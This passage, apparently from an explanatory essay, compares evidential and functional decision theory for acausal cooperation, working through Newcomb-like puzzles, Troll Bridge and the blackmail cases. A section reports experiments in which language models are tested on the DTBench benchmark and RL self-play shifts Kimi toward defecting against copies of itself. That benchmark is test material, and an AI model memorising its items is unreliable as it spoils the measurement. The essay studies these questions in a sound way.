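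Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, every act it takes under that policy must be the best one available given the policy, which philosophers call ratifiable. The proof assumes that the learner eventually almost always picks the act it values most, and that its estimates become accurate. Standard learning rules make the estimates accurate if the learner never stops experimenting, adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate, and faces rewards that vary smoothly with its policy. Some learners never settle. In Death in Damascus, for instance, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which a learner that always favours one act can't do.

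If the other player follows the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium. In the donation game, the only such policy is to keep, so two copies that draw their random numbers separately can only settle on keeping.

The learners estimate the conditional probabilities correctly. Once the policy is fixed, the copies' acts are independent, so d is 0. But the copies share the policy. If both always paid for a hundred rounds and then always kept for a hundred, each would record $9 a round for the first policy and nothing for the second. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to policies come to choose the one with the highest evidential expected utility. A learner can therefore get the evidential answer, but only if it experiments with policies rather than individual acts.

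The result also depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor doesn't foresee. Standard reinforcement learning then works normally, and the agent learns to take one box. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose practically at random while its source code reveals the probabilities.

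Their example of a self-driving car shows how an experiment can remove a dependence outside such puzzles. Each morning, the car chooses at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better because it causes fewer accidents. But if the company makes all its cars drive carefully, other drivers find out and start cutting in front of them. Journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

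### Learners that test recommendations

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, get a result more favourable to cooperation from a different kind of learner. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended act and a predicted reward. The agent must meet two conditions. First, in the long run, it must not expect more reward on average than it gets. Second, if a hypothesis's predicted reward keeps exceeding what the agent expects, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the recommended act. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between predicted and actual rewards in these tests grows without limit.

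Such an agent can run an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each gets a small regular allowance so that it can eventually bid again. The agent never needs to know what it would have received for an act it didn't take, and the theory doesn't define such rewards.

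Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can identify an option that always yields at least a certain reward when taken, its average reward will eventually be at least that high. The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. It also learns to pay in the donation game when playing with an exact copy that has the same history. The copy pays whenever the agent pays, so paying always yields $9. The agent must eventually average $9, which it can do only by paying nearly every time.

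These agents succeed where Bell and colleagues' learners fail because two exact copies test the same hypothesis in the same round, so the test does not break the correlation between them. Many other theories of learning require the agent to minimise regret, the difference between what it received and what it would have received from some other option. Minimising regret can require the agent to randomise. Oesterheld and colleagues deny that rationality requires minimising regret, partly because doing so can mean minimising the rewards the agent actually gets.

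When two separate agents of this kind play each other, they may or may not learn to cooperate. For any average outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself, some pair of these agents will end up arbitrarily close to that outcome. In the donation game, the most an agent can guarantee itself is $0, by keeping. Both agents might therefore learn to pay nearly always, or both might learn to pay almost never. One might also learn to pay nearly always while the other pays only about 11% of the time, which leaves the first about $0.10 ahead on average and the second about $9.89 ahead. As with Treutlein's dependency equilibria, the theory allows so many outcomes that an agent can't use it to work out which one to expect.

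Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends in the simple problems that philosophers discuss. But the agents don't work by estimating conditional probabilities, so their choices don't show that learners already estimate what EDT needs. Oesterheld and colleagues also know of no formal account in the literature of how to assign those probabilities in Newcomb-like problems. The guarantees for their agents hold only in the limit, after many decisions with feedback, and nobody gets such feedback about distant civilisations.

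Other researchers are working on infra-Bayesian learners, which consider a set of possible probability distributions and prepare for the worst of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses Newcomb's problem as an example and argues that causal and evidential agents both misrepresent the causal structure of their environment.

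### What self-knowledge does to the correlation

An evidential learner might stop cooperating for another reason, which Demski gave in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Such an agent may take one box in Newcomb's problem at first, because its prior favours simple hypotheses in which similar things correlate. With experience, it learns to take one box if the predictor knows more about its choice than the agent itself does, and both boxes otherwise.

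Suppose, for example, that in half the rounds of the donation game this agent is inclined to pay, and does so 90% of the time. In the other half it is inclined to keep, and pays only 10% of the time. The other agent pays exactly when this one is inclined to pay. Over all the rounds, the other agent pays 90% of the time when this agent pays and 10% of the time when it keeps, so d seems to be 0.8. But if this agent can tell which way it is inclined, it can sort its records by inclination. It will then find that the other agent always pays in the first group of rounds and never pays in the second, whatever this agent does. In both groups d is 0, so this agent does better by keeping.

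An agent that couldn't detect its own inclinations would keep paying. An agent facing an exact copy would also keep paying, because the copy makes the same choice even when the agent goes against its inclination. Agents that are only similar are more at risk, since they may share an inclination but not the final steps before a choice. An updateless agent could avoid this risk by choosing its policy before considering its inclinations, if it knew which prior to go back to.

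Demski also thinks that a causal learner would eventually make the same choices as an evidential one. If the predictor knows better than the agent, the agent can never learn by experiment that its choice has no effect on the prediction. He admits that this depends on contentious assumptions about how followers of CDT learn. If he is right, experience is a reason to pay attention to correlations, but not a reason to prefer EDT to a counterfactual theory whose followers learn them too.

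### Whether conditional probabilities can replace causal inference

An agent that sorts records must decide what to sort them by. Defenders of EDT often say that an agent can reproduce sound causal reasoning by conditioning on the common causes of its act and the outcome. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that this isn't always enough. He imagines a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes, and whose owner doesn't know how to repair it. The owner should leave it alone, because that won't change the chance that the computer works, while any interference will reduce that chance.

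Vassend shows that under EDT, both of these claims can't be true. The overall probability of the computer working is an average of its probabilities given each thing the owner might do, so if interfering gives a below-average chance, leaving the computer alone must give an above-average one. Suppose the chance is 0.9 if the owner leaves the computer alone and 0.5 if the owner interferes, and the owner is equally likely to do either. The overall probability is then 0.7, so leaving the computer alone raises it by 0.2. Intuitively, though, leaving the computer alone shouldn't change its chance of working.

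An owner who follows EDT will still leave the computer alone, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend objects that people can often see that they should do nothing without having any such numbers, and that EDT can't represent this inference. The objection matters less for a learner with plenty of experience, which already has the 0.9 from its records of what happens when it leaves the computer alone. It matters more for someone who has never faced the decision and has to work out, from observations of others, what their own act would be evidence of. People considering ECL are in that position. Even if they had data on how often similar strangers choose alike, they would need to decide which facts about themselves to condition on, and EDT does not provide a rule for that.

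### What a functional agent could learn from

A functional agent might also learn its dependencies from experience. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the large one. The agent begins with two hypotheses. On the physical hypothesis, the prediction stays the same whatever the agent does, and on the logical hypothesis, it changes to match. If the agent thinks it is 50% likely to take one box, these are the values of its options:

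| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | $5 | $6 |
| Logical hypothesis | $10 | $1 |

The agent may never adopt the logical hypothesis, even though that hypothesis predicts the payoff correctly whichever act the agent takes. Suppose the agent mostly believes the physical hypothesis, takes one box and gets $10. It concludes that the box was full and that it would have got $11 by taking both. It can never check this, so it may keep believing the physical hypothesis indefinitely. An agent that uses conditional estimates draws no conclusion about the act it didn't take. It learns over time that taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1.

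Demski lists this as still to be verified. His preferred remedy is to constrain the agent's counterfactuals so that they approach its conditional probabilities as it learns. If that works, a functional agent can learn its dependencies, but from the same data an evidential agent would use.

Demski had earlier suggested another source of data in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). An agent can run its own program on observations it hasn't made and see what it would do. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor fills the large one only if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. An agent that would take both never sees the large box full, so it can't learn from experience what happens when it takes both in that case. But it can calculate that it would take both, and observe that the predictor never fills the large box. Demski hadn't found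 an algorithm that uses these data properly, and he no longer endorses the post's proposed direction, though he would still welcome a version that worked.

An ordinary evidential learner would miss this information, but it is less useful for acausal cooperation with agents who are only similar. By running its own program, an agent learns what its exact copies would do, but not what an agent with a slightly different program would do. To learn that, it needs the other agent's program or a record of how often their choices match. With such a record, it could estimate the conditional probability directly.

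### Which theory language models favour

Language models make some of these questions practical, because developers run many copies of one model and many similar models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) investigates whether telling models how similar they are leads them to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answer to Newcomb-like questions. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee a high d, because two models that always cooperate agree every time, but neither learns anything about the other from its own choice.

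The questions come from a dataset that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024, now known as DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and random guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box. Models that score higher on the first kind tend to give more evidential answers to the second, with a correlation of about 0.8 across models. But EDT and FDT agree on most of the questions, so an evidential answer is usually also the one FDT would give.

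When researchers ask models to name the correct theory, the models tend to choose FDT. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 of its answers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave more varied answers, but when it rejected CDT it mostly chose FDT or UDT rather than EDT.

The main experiment in that post tested whether training can change these views. Kimi was trained on 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. For each version, Kimi produced 16 answers at a time. Each answer's grade was its average score against the other 15, and training reinforced the answer according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. If 8 answers cooperate and 8 defect, the cooperators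 average about −0.07 and the defectors about 1.07, so training makes defection more likely.

After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory, in a test with 1,000 samples. On the attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Before training, Kimi agreed in 0 of 20 answers that cooperating with a copy is irrational. After training, it agreed in 18 of 20.

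This resembles what Bell and colleagues proved. The 16 answers come from the same policy but vary at random, so the training compares acts that are no longer correlated. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) showed that when an overseer rewards an agent according to expected utility, the agent's behaviour can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. In Kimi's training, the grading rule rewarded what a follower of CDT would do. One commenter who prefers FDT thought that FDT should probably recommend defecting here too. A plausible reason is that if all 16 answers cooperate, every grade equals the average, so none is reinforced.

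The authors chose the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in the training of commercial models. But the experiment shows that a model's preference between decision theories can depend on how its developer trained it. The text a model learns from may matter too. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026), an informal survey of models' answers to philosophical puzzles, found that they all took one box, and suggests they may have picked up this view from people who write about decision theory online. If so, their agreement is hardly independent evidence for EDT or FDT.

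## Testing the evidential calculation on cases where it is said to fail

The main objection that proponents of FDT raise against EDT is that even an agent that has learned accurate conditional probabilities might be wrong to act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an EDT agent imagines taking an act, it keeps every correlation between that act and the rest of the world, including those that no mechanism would maintain if the agent acted differently. It therefore treats some acts as ways of getting good outcomes when they are only signs of them. The philosopher David Lewis called this managing the news. Soares and Levinstein say that EDT bases decisions on spurious correlations, and that CDT errs the other way by dismissing relevant correlations as spurious.

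FDT is supposed to tell these correlations apart. A good predictor models the agent's reasoning, so the forecast depends on what that reasoning would conclude. A disease may make some choice more common among the people who have it, but whether someone has the disease doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. An FDT agent takes the correlation with the predictor into account and ignores the correlation with the disease.

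ECL often relies on correlations that fall between the two. In Kollin's example of two agents that approximate the same ideal theory, neither agent models the other, and their choices tend to match only because the ideal influences both. If acting on a correlation that comes from a common cause is always a mistake, the evidential agent in that example is wrong to pay. So a defender of EDT can't answer the objection by promising to ignore all such correlations.

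### Smoking Lesion

The traditional counterexample to EDT takes place in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and, 99% of the time, gives them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a woman who doesn't know whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

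Suppose that 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. Her probability of cancer is then 59.8% conditional on smoking and 20.6% conditional on refraining. Refraining looks about $391,000 better, so she refrains. The lesion only has to be about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers for her to make this choice. But refraining doesn't change whether she has the lesion, so followers of CDT and FDT both smoke.

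The usual reply is the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and someone deciding whether to smoke can notice how much she wants to. Suppose 70% of people who feel a strong desire to smoke have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. A woman who has noticed this desire learns nothing more about the lesion from her choice, so under EDT she should smoke and get the $1,000.

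Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reply. They add that the case treats EDT unfairly, because if the woman lived among followers of EDT, none of them would smoke and there would be no correlation. For the problem to arise, she must live among people who decide in some other way, and not know it. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. Demski agrees about the verdict, saying in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that EDT and CDT do the same thing here. Kollin also thinks that an evidential agent that identifies with its algorithm would smoke. If it smokes because its decision theory recommends it, it differs from the smokers in the statistics, so those statistics no longer apply.

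However, the tickle defence can also undermine acausal cooperation. Eells thought it also led an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since the prediction and the choice both come from beliefs and desires that the agent can notice in advance. Similarly, an agent in the donation game stops paying once it sorts its records by its own inclinations.

This doesn't affect exact copies, but two strangers who share only an inclination stay linked only if they can't detect that inclination. An agent that couldn't detect its desire to smoke would also have to refrain from smoking. A supporter of ECL who relies on undetected common causes should therefore be prepared to accept EDT's original verdict in some version of Smoking Lesion.

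### XOR Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case that the tickle defence doesn't touch. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000, and then decides whether to send it. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

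- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter itself explains this rule. ("XOR" is the logician's abbreviation for "exactly one of the two".) If the predictor never makes a mistake, there are four possibilities:

| | The house has termites | The house has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She is disposed to pay | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
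| She is disposed to refuse | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

Once the letter has arrived, only two of these remain. If she pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. An EDT agent that has updated on the letter therefore pays, however unlikely termites were to begin with.

If the probability of termites is 1%, then before any letter arrives, a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. People who pay gain nothing for the extra $990, because they have termites just as often as people who refuse. They also get the letter 99% of the time, compared with 1% for people who refuse. Any competent predictor who knows that someone follows EDT can collect money from her in this way.

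Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the homeowner pays even if she understands her own desires perfectly and already knows that she will pay. She can avoid paying if she is certain that she will refuse, because she then can't condition on paying. But they object that a theory of rational choice should not depend on someone else first identifying the best act and convincing the agent that she will take it.

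She can also avoid paying by not updating. As an updateless evidential agent, she would judge each policy by her prior, which puts the probability of termites at 1% whichever policy she adopts. The expected cost is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so she would refuse without using any counterfactuals. The case therefore gives her a reason to stop updating, but no further reason to stop using conditional probabilities.

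A follower of CDT who updates also refuses to pay, because she holds the probability of termites fixed while comparing her acts. Someone determined to keep updating could therefore still use XOR Blackmail to argue for counterfactuals. Proponents of FDT can't, because they reject updating too. They also have another case in which CDT does no better than EDT.

In the Mechanical Blackmail case, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. EDT and CDT agents who update on the fact that it is running pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts the program. An updateless evidential agent does just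 as well, because conditional on a policy of refusing, the program is never started.

The two also agree when the blackmailer makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs an expected $900, less than the $1,000 cost of always paying, so both agents refuse. Once her error rate exceeds 0.1%, both pay.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski sorts decision problems this way. He lists XOR Blackmail, Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem as problems that call for some kind of updatelessness, and the five-and-ten problem, Death in Damascus and Troll Bridge as problems about counterfactuals. He has many reservations about updatelessness, but thinks it is still the best hope for the first group.

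*Operationalizing FDT* describes a logical version of XOR blackmail in which an updateless agent that decides by conditioning still burns its $10. Updatelessness is therefore not enough in this case, though the situation may never arise.

### Troll Bridge

An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Getting across is worth 10, and wading through a stream instead is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", the troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10. *Troll Bridge*, the post that made the problem widely known, credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, a researcher who has worked with Demski and Garrabrant.

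To give "dumb" an exact meaning, the post describes the agent's program. The agent is certain of everything its logic can prove, and gives probability 0 to everything its logic can refute. It then follows these rules:

- If it gives probability 0 to crossing, it crosses.
- If it gives probability 0 to staying off the bridge, it stays off.
- Otherwise, it takes the act with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays off if they are equal.

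The first two rules are meant to keep the agent from being certain of what it will do. An EDT agent can't evaluate an act that has probability 0, and an agent that can prove what it will do is open to spurious proofs like those in the five-and-ten problem. If an agent does the opposite of whatever it is certain it will do, it can't have such certainty unless its logic is inconsistent. This is known as the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A consistent agent would never cross for that reason, so it could cross safely and collect its 10.

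Instead, the agent can prove that crossing would be a disaster. Let L be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent's logic can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of L.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Because the agent is certain of whatever it can prove, it expects −10 from crossing, which is worse than the 0 it expects from staying off. It can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
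4. The only other reason it could have had is the chicken rule, so it must have given probability 0 to crossing.
5. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if there is a proof of L, then L is true.

The agent's logic can prove step 6, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove L. The agent then becomes certain that the bridge would blow up, so it doesn't cross.

The agent might reasonably worry that its logic is inconsistent, and it should then weigh that risk against the 10 it could gain. But the proof doesn't depend on how likely an inconsistency is or how bad the explosion would be. Even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still stay off, because it would be certain of an explosion otherwise.

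One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the reasoning was sane because an agent that crosses must have proved that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The reply is that this might excuse an agent that acts only on proofs, but an agent that uses probabilities should be able to take a calculated risk. The reply also compares the proof to the mistake of a chess player who rejects an unusual move because only a bad player would make it and a bad player would go on to lose. She should instead work out what the move leads to.

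Obvious changes to the program don't help. If ties go to crossing instead, the troll can also punish crossing after a tie, and much the same proof works. If the agent explores by sometimes crossing at random, the troll can punish exploration. A version that uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never crosses again. The agent only needs to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. It doesn't have to know every logical truth.

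Of all these cases, Troll Bridge gives the best reason for preferring counterfactuals to conditionals, because neither of Garrabrant's other two axes can explain the failure. The agent has observed nothing, so updating didn't cause the failure, and it doesn't matter whether the agent identifies with its body or its algorithm. Noticing its own desires doesn't help the agent, because the internal fault it fears is an inconsistency in its logic, which it can't rule out by introspection. *Troll Bridge* compares the problem to Smoking Lesion, since in both cases the agent avoids an act because it would be a sign of an internal fault. Its author, who is dissatisfied with how Smoking Lesion is set up, now thinks of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski said that one has to go to Troll Bridge to make evidential and causal approaches really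 differ. Garrabrant thought that ideal Bayesian agents can always use the tickle defence, so a formal example needs an agent that forms beliefs in some odd, non-Bayesian way, though he added that all real agents do.

Still, an argument against conditionals does not by itself support FDT. Eisenstat originally aimed the problem at a proposal to define logical counterfactuals by proof length, and it defeats both that proposal and modal UDT. An FDT agent will cross if it has the right logical counterfactuals, but nobody has yet defined them.

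### Demski's proposed ways out

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers several replies. The easiest is to let the agent use almost any counterfactuals, as long as they are right about the act it actually takes. Such an agent can prove that crossing leads to −10 and still expect 10 from crossing, so step 3 of the proof fails. Eisenstat favoured something like this for a while. Demski rejects it because the bookmaker in his Dutch book argument could exploit such an agent, and he says Eisenstat came to agree.

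Demski prefers a solution in which the two expectations are in fact equal but can differ under a supposition. Suppose an agent expects 10 from crossing on both measures. In the proof, the agent supposes that there is a proof of L. Under that supposition, its conditional expectation falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. An agent that acts on the counterfactual expectation would then cross because crossing looks good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The proof therefore cannot reach step 4, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. With no proof of L, the conditional expectation never actually falls, so the two expectations remain equal and the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

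The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent acts on a counterfactual that differs from its conditional. Demski thinks this would make the problem uninteresting. The troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide as EDT recommends, and since EDT recommends staying off the bridge, nobody could cross.

Another option is to redefine conditional bets. Under the usual ratio formula, a proof that A implies B settles the probability of B given A. Demski suggests treating a conditional bet as a basic contract, which the bookmaker refunds if A turns out false. The price of a bet that crossing goes well might then stay high even after the agent proves that crossing leads to disaster, as long as actual crossings keep turning out well. Demski would therefore give up the ratio formula even when A has positive probability, which he calls a radical step.

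Third, the agent could be less strict about believing what it proves. This can block the argument, but Demski finds it unprincipled, because stricter agents are otherwise harder to exploit and there seems to be no reason for an exception here.

None of these is a finished theory. Demski wrote in 2021 that he had not yet constructed any way out, and he left open how to guarantee that the two expectations would agree. He thinks that Troll Bridge shows the inferential theory is probably wrong, which is his name for the idea that an agent should evaluate an act as if it had learned that it would perform that act. If his preferred solution works, it keeps the numbers that evidential researchers use but derives them differently. For ECL, the numbers matter more than their source. A person estimating how their choice correlates with a distant stranger's would get the same answer whether or not conditioning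 is the fundamental way to reach it. But EDT would lose some of its claim to be simpler than FDT, since it too would need something beyond an ordinary credence function.

Troll Bridge also matters less for agents that don't reason about their own programs. A reinforcement learner that never looks for proofs may fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration, but if it initially expects crossing to go well, it will cross and keep crossing. People considering ECL don't search for proofs about themselves either. The problem matters more to anyone who wants EDT to be the right theory for an ideal agent, or who wants to build an agent that reasons logically and follows EDT.

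### Paying to see more red lights

A more recent counterexample involves neither a troll nor a predictor. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) try to show that Lewis was right to complain that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Levinstein had earlier written the defence of FDT with Soares. Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem is a poor test of Lewis's complaint, because FDT also recommends taking one box, and its reason for doing so has nothing to do with managing the news.

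In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before that, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes green with probability 0.9 after heads and red with probability 0.9 after tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash will also be red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

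Paying is obviously pointless. Yet EDT tells him to pay, as one can see by counting the red lights in 100 cases of heads and 100 cases of tails:

| | Red lights after heads | Red lights after tails | Share of red lights that come after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| John doesn't pay | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| John pays | 29 | 189 | 86.7% |

If John pays, he sees more red lights, and the extra ones come equally from heads and tails, so each red light is slightly weaker evidence of torture. His probability of torture is about 0.867 conditional on paying and 0.9 conditional on not paying. He may pay twice, but a reduction of 3.3 percentage points is worth $2 to anyone who would pay more than about $61 to avoid torture.

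These figures rest on an assumption about how people should respond to evidence when they don't know what time it is. Under the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John learns only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is then about 0.839 whether he pays or not, so he keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein say that most specialists reject the thesis, but they also change the case so that the result doesn't depend on it. A second coin flip determines which light is bright and which is dim, so John never has the same experience twice. All the major views then give 0.867 and 0.9.

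They consider this case more damaging than XOR Blackmail because John predicts only himself and interferes directly with his own evidence. They also compare it with a version of Newcomb's problem in which an EDT agent pays $1 not to learn what is in the opaque box. If the agent knew the contents, it would take both boxes, and the predictor would have foreseen that. Paying the dollar at least stops the agent from making a choice it now regards as bad, whereas no later choice depends on whether John rigs the device. For readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing John's two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike.

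Supporters of EDT often point out that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Isaacs and Levinstein use the same argument against EDT, since the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as non-payers, and payers end up poorer. They compare John to someone who pays a migraine-prediction company to send false warnings along with the real ones, so that each warning is less alarming. EDT wouldn't recommend buying the false warnings, because the risk of a migraine is the same either way. But once a warning arrives, it would be good news to learn that one had bought them. Similarly, John pays now because doing so is evidence that he paid before.

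The tickle defence can't help him, since the number of red lights depends on what he actually does. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that EDT would probably give a different answer if it required an agent's choice to remain the best one after the agent knew what it had chosen. They reject this requirement because it sometimes rules out every act.

Nobody seems to have published a reply, but the reply to XOR Blackmail works here too. Before John sees any light, his probability of torture is 0.5 under either policy. A policy of paying whenever he sees red costs him about $1.09 in expectation and a policy of not paying costs nothing, so an updateless evidential agent doesn't pay. Isaacs and Levinstein say their target is classic EDT, and the case succeeds against it. But it gives someone who has already stopped updating no reason to prefer counterfactuals.

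### Whether anyone can keep score

All these arguments compare how well agents do. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that proponents of FDT judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares use "utility achieved" to mean what agents who face a problem repeatedly can expect to get on average.

They admit that no theory wins in every problem. A predictor could, for example, reward only people who follow alphabetical decision theory, which says to take whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They therefore count only fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the result depends only on how it behaves in that problem. They say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

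Fairness is hard to define, though. Suppose a game punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The result depends only on what each player does, yet that FDT agent always loses and followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare its result with the result of a CDT agent facing a copy of itself, but they have no general way to translate a problem for one theory into the matching problem for another. Skalse (2021) presents a recipe for constructing a problem case for any decision theory, which suggests that every theory does worse than some other theory in some case. One response is to define when two decision problems are equivalent. Skalse gives a definition that would block the recipe, but adopting it would also change how we should compare theories in familiar cases such as Newcomb's problem.

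Oesterheld doubts that there is a neutral way to measure performance even on a single problem. He thinks each plausible measure corresponds fairly closely to some plausible decision theory, so choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a theory. In XOR Blackmail, for example, EDT wins among people who have received the letter, because those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. It loses among everyone who has heard the rumour, because those who would pay lose $10,990 on average and those who would refuse lose $10,000. In John's case, payers do better if we count torture per red light and worse if we count it per person.

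Isaacs and Levinstein largely agree with Oesterheld. They write that any sensible theory is the best one by its own standard, and conclude that the strongest objection to a theory is one that makes its standard look foolish. Counting torture per red light does look foolish, and most people would rather judge a response to blackmail by everyone the blackmailer might write to. But that counts people before they have observed anything, so it favours theories that don't update. By that count, an updateless evidential agent scores the same as an FDT agent in XOR Blackmail, Mechanical Blackmail and John's cell. Counterfactuals could earn more only in Troll Bridge, and the FDT agent can't get its 10 there until someone specifies which counterfactuals it uses.

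Kollin objects to the comparison on other grounds. Every decision problem includes an agent, and FDT and textbook EDT differ on what an agent is. If the agent is an algorithm, the two prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies are a single agent choosing once. If it is a physical thing, they are two agents whose choices match. He concludes that the theories are answers to different questions, so their scores are not comparable. One should first decide what agents are, and then compare theories that share that answer. If agents are algorithms, that means comparing FDT with an evidential theory that also treats the agent as an algorithm, and keeping the question of updating separate.

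To show the problem with judging a theory by its winnings, Kollin invents genetic decision theory, which holds that people with the same genes are the same agent. A follower of this theory cooperates with an identical twin and, if the twin does the same, "outperforms" CDT. Nobody would take that as evidence that people are their genes. A commenter objected that the theory is measurably wrong because identical twins sometimes choose differently. Kollin agreed and said this was his point, that the theory fails because it describes twins inaccurately, regardless of its winnings.

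Proponents of FDT can reply that they want to know which kind of agent to be or to build, and that how much money an agent ends up with doesn't depend on what philosophers think an agent is. One reader suggested settling the matter with a tournament in a simulated world of predictors, blackmailers and stranded hitchhikers. Kollin answered that the winner would depend on which problems came up most often.

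The result would also depend on whom the agents met. Suppose Kollin's approximating agents play the donation game in such a tournament without knowing each other's theory, and each follows its own. Two evidential agents, which condition on their choices, both pay and gain $9 each. Two agents that set only their own outputs both keep their dollars and gain nothing. If one of each kind meet, the evidential agent loses $1 and the other gains $10. The evidential agents will therefore do better than the others if the organiser pairs like with like, but worse if the organiser pairs agents at random.

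## Checking whether an evidential agent would replace its own decision theory

An agent that foresaw such a tournament might want to change its own decision theory before taking part. Yudkowsky and Soares count it against a theory if its followers would rather follow another, because they expect followers of the correct theory to endorse it. They say that followers of CDT and EDT would pay to bind themselves before some problems, while FDT is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable in fair problems". For example, a follower of FDT who receives a blackmail letter does not want to use CDT just this once, because it believes that an algorithm that did so would attract more blackmail.

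The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows why a follower of EDT might want to replace its decision theory. Suppose the small box holds $1,000, a full large box holds $1,000,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Before looking, the agent expects about $990,000 if it commits to leaving the small box and $11,000 if it plans to take both. But once it sees the full box, it would rather have $1,001,000 than $1,000,000, so it takes both. It therefore has a strong reason to commit in advance to leaving the small box, or to hand the decision to a successor that will leave it.

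Some defenders of CDT, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses. An updateless evidential agent doesn't face this conflict.

### Whether an AI system would repair itself

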